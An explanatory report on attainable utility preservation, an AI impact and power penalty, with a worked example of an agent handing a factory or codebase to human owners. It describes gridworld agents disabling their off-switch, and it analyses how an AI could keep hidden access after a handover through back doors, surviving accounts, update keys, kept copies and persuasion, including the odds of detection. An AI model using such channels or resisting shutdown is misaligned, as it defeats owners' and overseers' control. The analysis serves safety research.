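# How attainable utility preservation scores assets that an AI hands to human owners

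## How attainable utility preservation scores an agent

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a method for keeping an AI agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The agent earns reward for the task but loses part of it whenever an action changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Alexander Turner proposed the method in 2018, as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and developed it with several co-authors over the next few years. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) gives the example of a manufacturing robot. Rewarding the robot for each finished widget is simple, but listing everything it must not do along the way, such as spilling paint, breaking the conveyor belt or injuring a worker, is very hard. AUP replaces that list with one general penalty.

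AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it also works as a rough measure of power. It compares what the agent could achieve after acting with what the agent could have achieved by doing nothing. An AI might build a factory or write a large codebase and give it to people. Whether the AI has gained power by this measure depends on how much use the AI can still make of the asset, not on how much the asset is worth.

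In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but states that the thesis offers no approach that reliably stops AI agents from seeking power. A low AUP penalty is evidence about only one formal quantity, so a handover could score well and still be a bad idea.

### From reward to attainable utility

AUP uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a numerical score. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, which doors are open, and whether the machines are running. An action moves the world from one state to the next, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. In this literature, any reward function counts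 as a "goal", so one that gives 1 for every moment spent beside a window is as valid as one that rewards finished cars.

The agent adds up its reward over time, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. With γ = 0.996, a reward 100 steps away counts for about two thirds of the same reward now, and an endless stream of 1 per step adds up to 250. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) tested AUP on small grid-shaped worlds in *Conservative Agency* and found that a low γ led to large penalties for merely moving, since every step changed which rewards were close.

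These parts determine the Q-value of an action for a given goal, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then acts as well as possible for that goal. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, explained it more simply in an interview with Turner, saying that Q-values show how good your prospects are for a goal once you have made a particular move from your current position. A window-loving agent loses no reward at the moment it drops the only key to the window room down a drain, but the Q-value of that action is very low.

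Attainable utility is the highest expected total reward that an agent could get for a given goal from its present situation. It equals the Q-value of the agent's best available action. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018), the post that introduced the method, illustrates the idea by distinguishing the dollars a person has from the additional dollars they could get within a year by acting optimally. A newly qualified surgeon with an empty bank account could still earn a lot within a year.

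After giving the factory away, the agent no longer has it, just as the surgeon has no money. But attainable utility concerns what the agent could get from then on by any means open to it, including other people's cooperation. A transfer of title doesn't determine what the agent could still get.

### The penalty, part by part

The designer gives the agent a task reward R and a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_n$. An auxiliary goal is a reward function that the agent is not asked to pursue. The designer uses it only to measure the agent's abilities, by calculating how well the agent could do from its current state if that were its goal. The designer also needs a no-op, written ∅, which is the action of doing nothing, such as a robot standing still for one step.

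Turner and his co-authors define the AUP penalty for taking action a in state s as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

For each auxiliary goal, the agent calculates the absolute difference between the Q-value of acting and the Q-value of doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of these differences, so doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

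Suppose a robot can finish an errand by unlocking a storeroom full of blue paint. (The numbers here are invented.) One auxiliary goal rewards being near blue objects, so unlocking the storeroom raises that goal's Q-value from 50 to 70. Another rewards standing at a window on the far side of the building, and the detour to the storeroom lowers its Q-value from 50 to 45. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of these changes, 20 + 5 = 25.

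A raw penalty of 25 means little on its own, because the units of the auxiliary goals are arbitrary. If the designer multiplied every auxiliary reward by ten, the penalty would become 250 and nothing about the robot's behaviour would have changed. So the method divides by a scaling term, for which the simplest choice is the agent's total ability under the no-op:

$$\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

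In the storeroom case the scale is 50 + 50 = 100, and the scaled penalty is 0.25. The paper also allows scaling by the penalty of some mild action. The 2018 post had proposed this, with an imaginary device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip as the unit of impact.

The last part is the penalty weight, written λ (lambda), which sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. The full reward is

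$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

With a task reward of 1 for the errand and λ = 0.67, the default in the gridworld experiments, the robot gets 1 − 0.67 × 0.25, or about 0.83, so unlocking the storeroom is still worthwhile. At λ = 5 the same action would score −0.25, and the robot would do better to stand still. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's view of how badly the task reward might be misspecified, so a designer who trusts the reward less should set λ higher.

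If an action wipes out every ability the agent has, the penalty equals the scale, so exactly λ is deducted from the agent's reward. The deduction is also λ if an action doubles every auxiliary Q-value. When rewards are never negative, Q-values can't fall below zero, so the deduction for losing abilities never exceeds λ. The deduction for gains has no such limit. It is 2λ for an asset that triples every Q-value and 10λ for one that multiplies them by eleven. AUP should therefore be strictest about large acquisitions, such as a factory.

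The scaling also shrinks the penalty for an agent that can already do a lot. A gain of 20 adds a penalty of 0.2λ when the scale is 100, but only 0.002λ when the scale is 10,000. On this version of the formula, an AI with wide abilities would therefore receive a very small penalty for adding one more factory of a given size.

The agent maximizes the discounted total of this reward, so an action with a large one-off penalty can still raise the total if it brings in task reward for long enough afterwards. How often the agent is penalized depends on the baseline, the situation with which an action's result is compared. The formula above uses a fresh no-op at every step as the baseline.

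### Two ways to change what an agent can do

*Towards a New Impact Measure* sorts the changes that AUP counts into two kinds. Some actions close off possibilities, which the post calls opportunity cost. Its example is a planet turned into paperclips, after which the agent can no longer use the energy and material for anything else. Other actions open up possibilities. Money, tools, knowledge and computing power all put an agent in a better position for almost any goal. The tendency of very different goals to favour the same useful steps is usually called instrumental convergence.

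Attainable utility preservation penalizes increases in an agent's ability to achieve goals as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues admit in the gridworld paper that this looks odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better at the thing people want. They penalize increases to discourage the agent from resisting correction. Suppose the agent expects its operators to shut it down if it does nothing. A switched-off agent can achieve no goal, so all its Q-values under the no-op are low. If it avoids shutdown, say by hiding in the factory, its Q-values rise by comparison. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage hiding, but a penalty on the absolute change does. In the gridworld tests, agents penalized only for decreases disabled their off-switch, while agents using the full method left it alone, provided that the comparison covered several steps ahead.

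Without the absolute value, the penalty would count only decreases in the agent's abilities, and handing over an asset would hardly affect it. Building a factory mostly gives an agent new abilities, so it would incur almost no penalty, whoever ended up owning it.

The 2018 post also has a small theorem, "No free attainable utility", about how hard the penalty is to avoid. If an action changes how well the agent can do at its own goal, it also changes the agent's prospects for at least one other goal. An agent does better at its own goal because it can now bring about some favourable run of observations with higher probability, and any other goal that scores the same observations highly must gain as well. In the post, the set of auxiliary goals is certain to include the affected goal because it contains every goal that a computer could evaluate, but a designer who samples thirty goals might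 miss it.

### Why goals with no relation to the task can work

The experimenters in the gridworld paper made each auxiliary goal by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. These goals had nothing to do with vases, workers or off-switches, yet the agents avoided the side effects that the experimenters had in mind. In the test that varied the number of goals, five were enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later got good results from a single auxiliary goal in far larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. They used a small neural network to generate that goal, because pure noise over billions of states would have been too hard to learn from.

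It is reasonable to be suspicious of this. Turner told Filan on AXRP that when he wrote the first paper he had no formal explanation, only an intuition that abilities rise and fall together. For example, if you die, you can't do either of two unrelated things, and if you become faster, you can probably do both better. He wrote his next paper largely to find out what about the structure of the world makes this true.

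In that paper, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in physical restraints has little power because most goals have become harder. The formal version takes the agent's attainable utility in a state, written $V^*_R(s)$ for goal R, and averages it over randomly drawn goals:

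$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s)-R(s)\,\big]$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction in front converts a discounted total into something like an average reward per step.

Suppose each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3 on average. With n such states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). More options therefore raise the expected score, though each new option adds less than the one before, and the calculation doesn't require knowing what any goal is about.

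The same arithmetic explains why a small sample of goals can detect a large change in power. Suppose an agent can reach 10 states and an action opens up 90 more. For a random goal, each of the 100 states is equally likely to be the best, so about nine goals in ten register a gain because their best state is a new one. If the action opened up only one new state, about one goal in eleven would register a gain, and a sample of five random goals would probably miss the change. Real resources are easier to detect than in this example, because they often shorten the route to states the agent could already reach, and discounting gives a shorter route a higher Q-value.

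Not every goal behaves this way. A goal that rewards only being switched off is best served by shutdown, and Turner and colleagues note that measuring power by that goal alone would make the switched-off state the most powerful. Their results concern most goals over a given set of states, which is enough for the method as long as the designer draws the auxiliary goals without a strong bias.

The AUP penalty is closely related to power but not the same. Power is an average of attainable utilities, so a rise in one goal can cancel a fall in another. AUP takes the size of each change before adding, which prevents this cancellation. In the storeroom case, the net change was +15 and the penalty was 25. The penalty per goal is never smaller than the change in average ability, but it can be much larger, and an agent that merely moves things around will be penalized even if its power hasn't changed.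 A penalty near zero is therefore fairly good evidence that the agent has gained no power over the goals in question, but a moderate penalty leaves this unclear.

### Whose abilities count

The penalty uses only the agent's own Q-values, with no term for what the operators, the neighbours or the people who receive the factory can do. *Towards a New Impact Measure* grants that one might prefer to define impact by what humanity can attain, but uses the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy because the human version is complicated and, in Turner's judgement, the proxy gives better behaviour.

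In the AXRP interview, Filan challenged Turner on measuring what the robot can achieve instead of what people can. If a robot breaks someone's vase, he argued, the harm is that the owner can no longer put it on the table, and the robot's lost opportunities seem irrelevant. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason, because a designer knows exactly which actions a robot can take but has no good way to list or quantify a person's. His more principled defence was that, as long as people can still correct the robot and it can still do the right thing, what it can achieve is a lower bound on what people can get by directing it. He conceded that the match is loose, since a robot might be able to get through more coffee per minute than its owner, and he accepted that AUP's usefulness depends on people keeping some ability to redirect the agent.

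The defence works best for a vase in the robot's own workspace, where people get what they want through the robot. It works less well for a factory that the agent hands over, because the new owners can run it without the agent. Their abilities may rise a great deal while the agent's stay the same, and the sum includes only changes in the agent's abilities.

In Turner's illustrated account of the idea, a paperclip-making agent considers several plans. Building lots of factories, copying itself and doing nothing are all crossed out. Doing nothing incurs no penalty, but it makes no paperclips either. The method should encourage a narrow improvement in the efficiency of paperclip production. Factories, and the money and machinery that come with them, would help the agent with a great many goals, while a better way of bending wire helps with paperclips and very little else. The 2018 post makes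 the same distinction for software, where improving one algorithm for the job at hand changes most attainable utilities far less than writing powerful optimization algorithms that apply almost anywhere. By that standard, writing a general-purpose planning system would change them far more than writing a payroll program of the same length.

The illustration describes an idealized AUP, a task reward minus a penalty for changes in the agent's power, which Turner distinguishes from any particular formula. The paperclip maker would presumably keep using the factories it built, in which case its attainable utilities would rise for nearly every goal and the penalty would be large. The illustration doesn't cover an agent that builds the factories and then transfers ownership of them.

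## The same asset kept and handed over: a worked example

The eight-state example below covers the case that the paperclip illustration leaves out. It is original to this report, no published experiment tests it, and its numbers are simple enough to check by hand.

This example has eight situations. In four of them, the agent is in a workshop, a meadow, a harbour or a library, and it can reach these unaided. In the other four, a factory makes bicycles, pumps, tents or glass. The agent can build the factory, but whoever controls it can choose what it makes, so the agent can bring about one of these four situations only if it can get the factory to make that product.

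Each auxiliary goal gives each of the eight situations an independent random score, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a given goal, the agent moves to the highest-scoring situation it can reach and stays there, so its attainable utility per step is that situation's score.

With n situations, that highest score averages n/(n + 1), the same rule that gave the earlier power figures. The chance that all n scores fall below some number x is $x^n$, so the chance that the best one exceeds x is $1 - x^n$, and adding this up over all x from 0 to 1 gives the average:

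$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx=1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

These are scores per step, while the Q-values in the AUP formula are discounted totals, which are 250 times as large at γ = 0.996. The scaled penalty is the same either way, because that factor appears in both the penalty and the scale and cancels.

### Keeping the factory

Without the factory, the agent has four situations and an average attainable utility of 4/5, or 0.800. If it builds the factory and keeps it, it has eight situations and an average of 8/9, or 0.889. The agent can ignore extra options, so they never leave a goal worse off, and the average absolute change equals the gain of 0.089. Dividing by the scale gives 0.089/0.800 = 0.111, so the agent loses 0.111 times the penalty weight λ.

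At the gridworld default of λ = 0.67, the penalty lowers the agent's reward by 0.074. If the task reward for building the factory is 1, the agent still nets 0.926, a small reduction for doubling the number of things it can do. The penalty would outweigh the reward only if λ were above 9. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which restates AUP, lists the lack of a principled way to choose λ to meet a given safety target as one of the original method's limitations. Building and keeping the factory is worthwhile at λ = 0.67 but not at λ = 10, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between those values.

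The gain also varies a lot between goals. For half of them, the best of the eight situations is one the agent could already reach, so the factory changes nothing. The other half gain 0.178 on average. With the default sample of 30 goals, the average gain will usually be within about 0.025 of the expected 0.089. With one goal, there is a 50% chance that the factory adds nothing to the penalty. These odds don't apply directly to the single goal that Turner and colleagues used in the Game of Life worlds, because its scores for different states weren't independent.

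### Handing it over

Now suppose the agent builds the same factory but gives it to a town cooperative, and no plan available to the agent can affect what the cooperative makes. The agent again has only its workshop, meadow, harbour and library, so its attainable utility for every goal is the same as if it had done nothing. The penalty for each goal is zero, so the total penalty is zero at any value of λ.

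This calculation treats building the factory and handing it over as one action and compares it with doing nothing. If the task reward is the same whether the agent keeps the factory or gives it away, giving it away scores 0.111λ higher. A designer who scores the two steps separately can get a different total.

The closed-channel condition is hard to meet because attainable utility is calculated from the best possible plan for each goal. The gain is zero only if no plan, however long, gives the agent access to the bicycles or the glass again.

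### What makes a transfer real

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, the economists Hart and Moore (1990) use a definition of ownership that suits this question better than legal title. They start from the idea that an owner holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide how the asset is used wherever a contract hasn't already settled it. Their model narrows this to the ability to exclude others from the asset. The owner of a machine decides who can work on it, and the owner of an insurance company's client list decides who can see it. They distinguish this from a right to the asset's profits, which often goes with control but doesn't have to.

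By analogy, a transfer from an AI to people is real if the new owners can do three things:

- decide how the asset is used;
- shut the agent out of it;
- refuse what the agent asks for.

An AI that gives a company its codebase but keeps the only key for deploying new versions fails the second test. An AI also fails it by leaving itself a back door that the owners can't find and close.

A contract can undermine the first test without any deception. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* describes the owner of an asset as free to use it in any way that a prior contract, custom or law doesn't rule out. Its example is a factory owner who sets the maintenance policy and the speed of the production line, to the extent that the initial contract didn't specify them. An AI that built the factory might also draft the handover contract, and it could reserve the night shift for its own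 projects. The cooperative would then own the factory but have no control over how it is used for a third of the working day.

The third test fails if the owners can't realistically say no. If only the agent knows how to keep the machines running, the cooperative can turn down a request in principle but would lose production if it did. Hart and Moore describe the same pressure between people. Workers who need an asset to be productive act partly in the interest of whoever could exclude them from it, because they will have to bargain with that person later. Programmers who depend on an AI's deployment key would be in a similar position, regardless of legal ownership.

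Hart and Moore also give an example in which an owner can hand an asset to someone else and lose nothing. A chef can learn a skill, at a cost of 100, that will be worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard one particular yacht. If either the chef or the tycoon owns the yacht, only the two of them have to agree, so they split the 240 and the chef receives 120. If the skipper owns it, all three have to agree, and the chef's share falls to 80.

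After a transfer, an agent is in the chef's position. It can still benefit from the factory through three channels. It can operate the factory itself, using a password, a back door or a right it kept in the contract (access). It can talk the owners, who run the factory, into making what its goal requires (persuasion). Or it can buy the output or the factory itself (purchase).

Owners who can exclude the AI can close the access channel. Their right to refuse has less effect on the persuasion and purchase channels, because they may still say yes. Those two channels therefore remain uncertain after a real transfer, and the example needs a way to score them.

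### A channel that works some of the time

Suppose that one channel works with probability p and costs nothing to try. If it works, the agent can reach all eight situations. If it fails, the agent still has its original four. For a given goal, write u for the best score among the four and w for the best score among all eight. The goal's attainable utility after the handover is

$$p\,w+(1-p)\,u=u+p\,(w-u)$$

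Doing nothing would have given u, so the change is p(w − u), which is never negative. Averaged over all goals, w − u is 0.089, so the channel adds p × 0.089. If the agent has a one-in-four chance of getting the cooperative to make whatever the agent wants, the channel adds 0.022. The scaled penalty is then 0.028, or 0.019 after multiplying by λ = 0.67. At p = 1 the result is the same as if the agent owned the factory, and at p = 0 it is the same as for the closed transfer.

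The rule is exact because the agent chooses where to settle after it learns whether the attempt worked. It holds however the goals assign their scores. A free channel that works with probability p always gives a fraction p of the gain from owning the asset.

The average is p × 0.089 only if the agent loses nothing by trying. Otherwise, it would try only for goals where the expected gain exceeded the loss, and the average would be lower. Buying requires the agent to pay a price, and a failed attempt at persuasion could lose it goodwill.

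The rule also assumes that p is unrelated to the size of each goal's gain, but owners may be more willing to grant some requests than others. If the cooperative would happily switch from tents to pumps but would never make glass, the agent has a good chance with goals that need pumps and none with goals that need glass. The correct figure is then the average, over all goals, of each goal's chance multiplied by its gain. This is less than p × 0.089 if the owners tend to refuse the requests that would help the agent most, as sensible owners might, and more if they tend to grant them.

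Adding a second free channel raises the agent's chance of success, but by less than that channel's own chance. Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of persuading the owners and, independently, a 10% chance that a forgotten password still works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75 × 0.90, or 32.5%, and the gain is 0.029.

Partial control is worth more than its share of the factory suggests. If the agent can always get bicycles but never pumps, tents or glass, it has five situations and an average of 5/6. That is a gain of 0.033, so one product in four gives the agent more than a third of what the whole factory would. The gain is also larger than the 0.022 from a one-in-four chance at everything, so a contract that reserves a single production line for the agent can matter more than a fair chance of persuading the owners.

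### When the owners' use changes the agent's surroundings

A transfer with every channel closed can still produce a penalty. Suppose the cooperative paves the meadow to park its lorries. The agent can still go there, but the car park's score under each goal is drawn at random, independently of the meadow's. The agent still has four situations with four independent scores, so its average attainable utility remains 0.800 and its power in the formal sense hasn't changed.

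The best available score does change for individual goals. Under one goal, the meadow scores 0.90, the library 0.70, and the workshop, the harbour and the new car park below 0.70, so the best available score drops from 0.90 to 0.70. Under another, the meadow scores 0.10, the workshop 0.60, the car park 0.80 and the rest below 0.60, so the best score rises from 0.60 to 0.80. Over these two goals, the average change is zero and the average absolute change is 0.20. As in the storeroom case, the rise and the fall can't cancel in the penalty.

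The average over all goals takes one line of algebra. Let a be a goal's best score before the paving and b its best score afterwards. The absolute difference |a − b| always equals twice the larger of the two, minus both. The larger of the two is the best of five scores, namely the three unchanged situations, the meadow and the car park, and that averages 5/6. Both a and b average 4/5. So the average absolute change is

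$$2\times\frac{5}{6}-\frac{4}{5}-\frac{4}{5}=2\left(\frac{5}{6}-\frac{4}{5}\right)=0.067$$

The scaled penalty is 0.083, three quarters of the penalty for keeping the factory. An open channel that worked 75% of the time would give the same penalty. Attainable utility changes for two in five goals, those for which either the meadow or the car park is the best of the five situations, rising for half of them and falling for the other half.

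The cooperative could change more of the agent's surroundings than one meadow, or it could fence the meadow off and leave the agent with three situations. The table lists these cases with the earlier ones.

| What happens | Average attainable utility | Average absolute change per goal | Scaled penalty, to multiply by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does nothing | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent keeps the factory | 0.889 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
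| Handover, every channel closed | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| Handover, one free channel with p = 0.25 | 0.822 | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Closed handover, owners replace one situation | 0.800 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| Closed handover, owners replace two situations | 0.800 | 0.114 | 0.143 |
| Closed handover, owners remove one situation | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.063 |

If the owners replace two of the four situations, the agent receives a larger penalty for an honest transfer than it would have received for keeping the factory.

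Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wants from the penalty. AUP began as a way to avoid side effects, and paving a meadow that somebody may have liked is a side effect of building the factory. The agent couldn't steer the cooperative's decision, but it could have declined to build the factory, so it is reasonable for the decision to count against building. As a measure of power, though, the penalty gives a false alarm, because the agent has gained no power.

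A designer can separate the two cases with almost no extra computation by adding up the changes already calculated, once with their signs and once without. When the agent keeps the factory, or has a free channel into it, the two totals are equal. When the owners only swap one situation for another, the signed total averages out to about zero. The comparison fails when both happen at once. For instance, if the agent keeps a hidden way into the factory while the factory's smoke ruins the harbour, the signed total mixes a gain in power with an unrelated loss. The test is rough and needs a reasonably large sample of goals.

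The false alarm also gives the agent an incentive to transfer less control to the owners. The agent can bring the penalty for the paved meadow down to zero by adding a clause to the contract that forbids the cooperative to pave it. At λ = 9, the clause would remove a penalty of 0.75, which is equal to most of the reward for the task.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in a different method, which rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Such an agent has a reason to interfere when someone else is about to do something irreversible that would make those tasks harder. To fix this, the paper introduces a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing, and rewards the agent only for tasks that would have been achievable under that policy. The paper proves that this removes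 the incentive to interfere in deterministic settings, and the fix worked in its gridworld tests.

The filter would probably not help with the meadow. If the agent had done nothing, there would have been no factory, lorries or car park. Tasks that need the meadow would have been achievable by default, so they stay on the list, and paving the meadow still counts as a loss. The filter protects other people's actions when those would have happened anyway, but the cooperative paves the meadow only because the agent gave it a factory.

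AUP's own baseline has the same gap. Turner and colleagues compare each action with a fresh no-op partly to account for how other agents, such as humans, respond. Once the cooperative has the factory, it carries out its decisions whether or not the agent acts, so they cancel out in later comparisons. They don't cancel out at the handover itself, because the Q-value of handing over the factory includes everything the agent expects the cooperative to do with it, while the Q-value of doing nothing doesn't.

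### What the figures depend on

The scaled penalty of 0.111 for keeping the factory would not hold in a more realistic setting, because it depends on scores being spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each goal instead depends on only a few things, so that every situation scores 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise, four situations give an average of 0.344 and eight give 0.570. The scaled penalty then rises to 0.656, because new options add much more when goals are hard to satisfy. The zero for a closed transfer and the rule for a channel with probability p hold in both versions.

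Independent scores are also a strong assumption. If the agent's workshop could already make bicycles, a bicycle factory would score about the same as the workshop under most goals, and having it would add little. If every product exactly duplicated something the agent can already do, keeping the factory would add nothing. Some of the owners' changes would matter less for the same reason. Under a goal about open spaces, a car park might score about the same as the meadow it replaced, so the goal's attainable utility would hardly change.

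The example also assumes that the agent can reach any available situation in one step and stay there. Turner and colleagues prove that a state's power is at its maximum under exactly these conditions, where it equals the average of the highest available score. In practice, reaching a situation takes time, and discounting makes slower routes worth less. If a channel into the factory takes 100 steps to open, and the agent waits in its best existing situation until then, the gain at γ = 0.996 shrinks from 0.089 to about 0.060. The delay affects the score in the same way as a lower p.

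Distance can also raise the figure, because a factory that made vehicles might shorten trips the agent can already make. The factory can't do this in the example, where every trip already takes one step.

The example assumes that the agent plans perfectly, as the definition of attainable utility requires. For persuasion, p is therefore the success rate of the best argument anyone could put to the owners, which may be far better than any the agent would think of. A working system has to estimate its Q-values, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists the need to compute the optimal ones as a limitation of the method. If an agent's estimates miss a persuasive argument, it would score the handover as though it could not persuade the owners, and its penalty would be too low.

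## Access that the agent keeps after the transfer

The eight-state example gives each channel a single probability p of working. For access, p has to cover quite different things. After handing over a factory or a codebase, an agent might still have a password, install updates, run the machines remotely, carry out repairs, keep a copy of the designs or remember how everything works. The owners have to end each of these in a different way, and they may not be able to end some of them.

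Hart and Moore treat ownership as the source of power over an asset. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Rajan and Zingales identify another source, access to a critical resource. A firm can give people power by controlling who works with the resource, without making them owners of it. Rajan and Zingales argue that this can work better than ownership, partly because the power people get from access depends more on whether they make the right investment, such as learning to use the resource well. An AI that has just built a codebase has already learned to use it, so it can make good use of any access it keeps.

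### Keys, updates, operation and repairs

An agent that still has a working login to the factory's control system can have the factory make whatever best serves a given goal. If it has the password to a program's servers, it can read the data, change the program or use the computers for something unrelated. The owners can end this access by changing the locks and closing the accounts, but only if they know about all of them. Suppose the agent set up ten accounts during construction, and each has an independent 5% chance of surviving the owners' clean-up. The chance that at least one survives is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. If the agent loses nothing by trying them all, the ten accounts add 0.036 to its average attainable utility in the eight-state example, compared with 0.004 for a single account.

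The right to push updates lets the agent change the asset after the owners have accepted it. This also applies to a factory if software controls its machines. An update can make the asset serve a new goal or create a new account, so the agent can regain access even after the owners cancel every password if they keep installing its updates. To prevent this, they have to take over the signing key (the secret code that proves an update is genuine) and install only updates they have approved. Then p depends on how well they check. They could also refuse all updates, but that would leave known faults unfixed.

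Remote operation is the most direct form of access. If the agent runs the production line for the cooperative, it can switch from pumps to glass whenever a goal requires glass, and p is close to 1 until somebody notices. The owners can end this access with on-site controls that override the remote ones, if they also have staff who can run the line.

A maintenance contract gives the agent access only some of the time. Suppose the next visit is 50 steps away and one visit is enough to switch the factory permanently to the product the agent's goal favours. Discounting reduces the gain from 0.089, the figure for owning the factory, to 0.089 × 0.996⁵⁰, or 0.073, which is still more than four fifths as much. If the cooperative resets the line as soon as each one-step visit ends, the gain falls below 0.002. Inspecting and resetting the line after each visit therefore reduces the agent's abilities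 far more than leaving a longer gap between visits, though the access ends completely only when someone else can do the repairs.

### Copies and knowledge

A resource is rivalrous if one person's use of it is incompatible with another's. Stern (2024), in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*, calls this concept central to modern accounts of property. A production line is rivalrous because it can't make glass for the agent while it is making tents for the cooperative. Owners who take control of the line can therefore also end the agent's use of it.

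For most goals, an agent that hands over a program and keeps a copy can still do everything with the code that it could do before, even while the owners run it. Many writers treat information as nonrivalrous, because one person can use an invention without taking it away from anyone else. Stern disputes this, and some uses of code clearly do conflict. A trading program, for instance, may make money only while nobody else runs it. The owners can ask the agent to delete its copies, but they would have to check every place where it might have stored one. Once the agent or anyone else has published the code, deleting those copies doesn't remove the agent's access.

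The agent can lose only the running system, with its data and users. Suppose the asset in the eight-state example is a codebase, and two of its four situations need only the code, such as running a private version of the program. The other two need the running system, such as reading the customers' records or changing what the program does for them. If the agent keeps a copy but loses every route into the system, it can reach six situations, with an average attainable utility of 6/7, or 0.857. It gains 0.057 over doing nothing, almost two thirds of what it would gain by keeping everything. The rule for a channel that works with probability p then applies to the remaining 0.032, which depends on access to the running system.

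| What the agent still has | Average gain per goal | Scaled penalty, to multiply by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Factory: nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Factory: a free 25% chance of access | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Codebase: a copy, and no way into the running system | 0.057 | 0.071 |
| Codebase: a copy, and a free 25% chance of access to the running system | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Either asset, kept in full | 0.089 | 0.111 |

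The even split between code and running system is arbitrary. Nearly all the value of a mathematical library is in its code, so the handover would hardly lower the penalty. A hospital's booking system is useful mostly because of its records and its connections to the wards, which hold nearly all its value, so handing it over would affect the penalty much as it does for a factory.

The copy also adds less to the abilities of an agent that is better at programming, because that agent could rewrite the code more easily. Suppose rewriting it would take 100 steps, and the agent could still do so if it did nothing now. The copy then saves it only the 100-step wait, and the gain at γ = 0.996, excluding the running system, drops from 0.057 to 0.019.

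Knowledge is harder to take back than a copy. In *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, Rajan and Zingales (2000) use the example of a watchmaker with a better way of making watches. She needs managers to produce on a large scale, but any manager who works directly with her can observe the method and set up as a rival. A manager using the stolen method makes 0.75 for every 1 he would have made under her, and Rajan and Zingales call this 75% the degree of expropriability. A manager who deals only with another manager never sees the method, so he cannot steal it.

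An agent that built an asset knows how to build it again. It could recover close to 100% of a codebase this way, but to rebuild a factory it would still need land, steel and money. It also knows the weak points of both, which could help it regain access. This knowledge becomes less useful as the owners change the asset, and whoever operates the agent could erase its memory or shut it down.

Limiting what the agent learns is more reliable than withdrawing a codebase from the agent that wrote it, because by then the agent has already learned it. Rajan and Zingales mention the watchmaker Abraham-Louis Breguet, who planned to divide production so that no single worker could learn the whole technique. Owners could do the same by giving parts of a codebase to different agents, if those agents couldn't pool what they knew. *In Search of New Foundations* (Zingales, 2000) distinguishes ownership,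 which gives the right to withdraw a resource after people have invested in it, from control over access, which works before they invest.

The users may not stay with the owners either. In 1994, shareholders of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi voted down an option package for its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, several senior executives followed, and their new agency soon won some of the old firm's most important clients. Rajan and Zingales (2001) use the case in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* to argue that the legal owners of a firm built on people's skills may not hold the power in it. If a program's users rely on the AI that wrote it, the AI could offer them its own copy and might then be able to reach the two situations that needed the running system. That would take longer than using a key and would need the users' agreement.

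### Permission and ability

The owners may leave the agent's access in place but forbid the agent to use it. *A Theory of Access* defines access as "the ability to derive benefits from things" and property as the right to benefit from them. Attainable utility measures ability. The decision process in which Turner and colleagues define the penalty does not represent permission, so the calculation includes every action the agent can take, including forbidden ones.

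Access that the agent never uses still counts in full, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would use it. An agent that keeps a working key to the cooperative's factory in a drawer for ten years receives the same penalty at the handover as one that intends to use the key the next morning. A promise not to use the key doesn't change the score.

A rule does matter if somebody enforces it and the agent's model of the world includes the enforcement. The worked examples in *Towards a New Impact Measure* let a human act in turn with the agent and switch it off, which reduces its attainable utility to zero. The eight-state example can include the same response. Suppose the agent has a key that always works, but with probability q the owners notice it entering and shut it down immediately and permanently. For a given goal, let u be the best score among the agent's own four situations and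 v the best among the factory's four. Entering is worth (1 − q)v on average and staying out is worth u, so the agent would enter only for goals where (1 − q)v is larger. Both u and v are the best of four random numbers, so with c = 1 − q the average gain is

$$\int_0^{c} t^4\left(1-\frac{t^4}{c^4}\right)dt=\frac{4}{45}\,c^5\approx 0.089\,(1-q)^5$$

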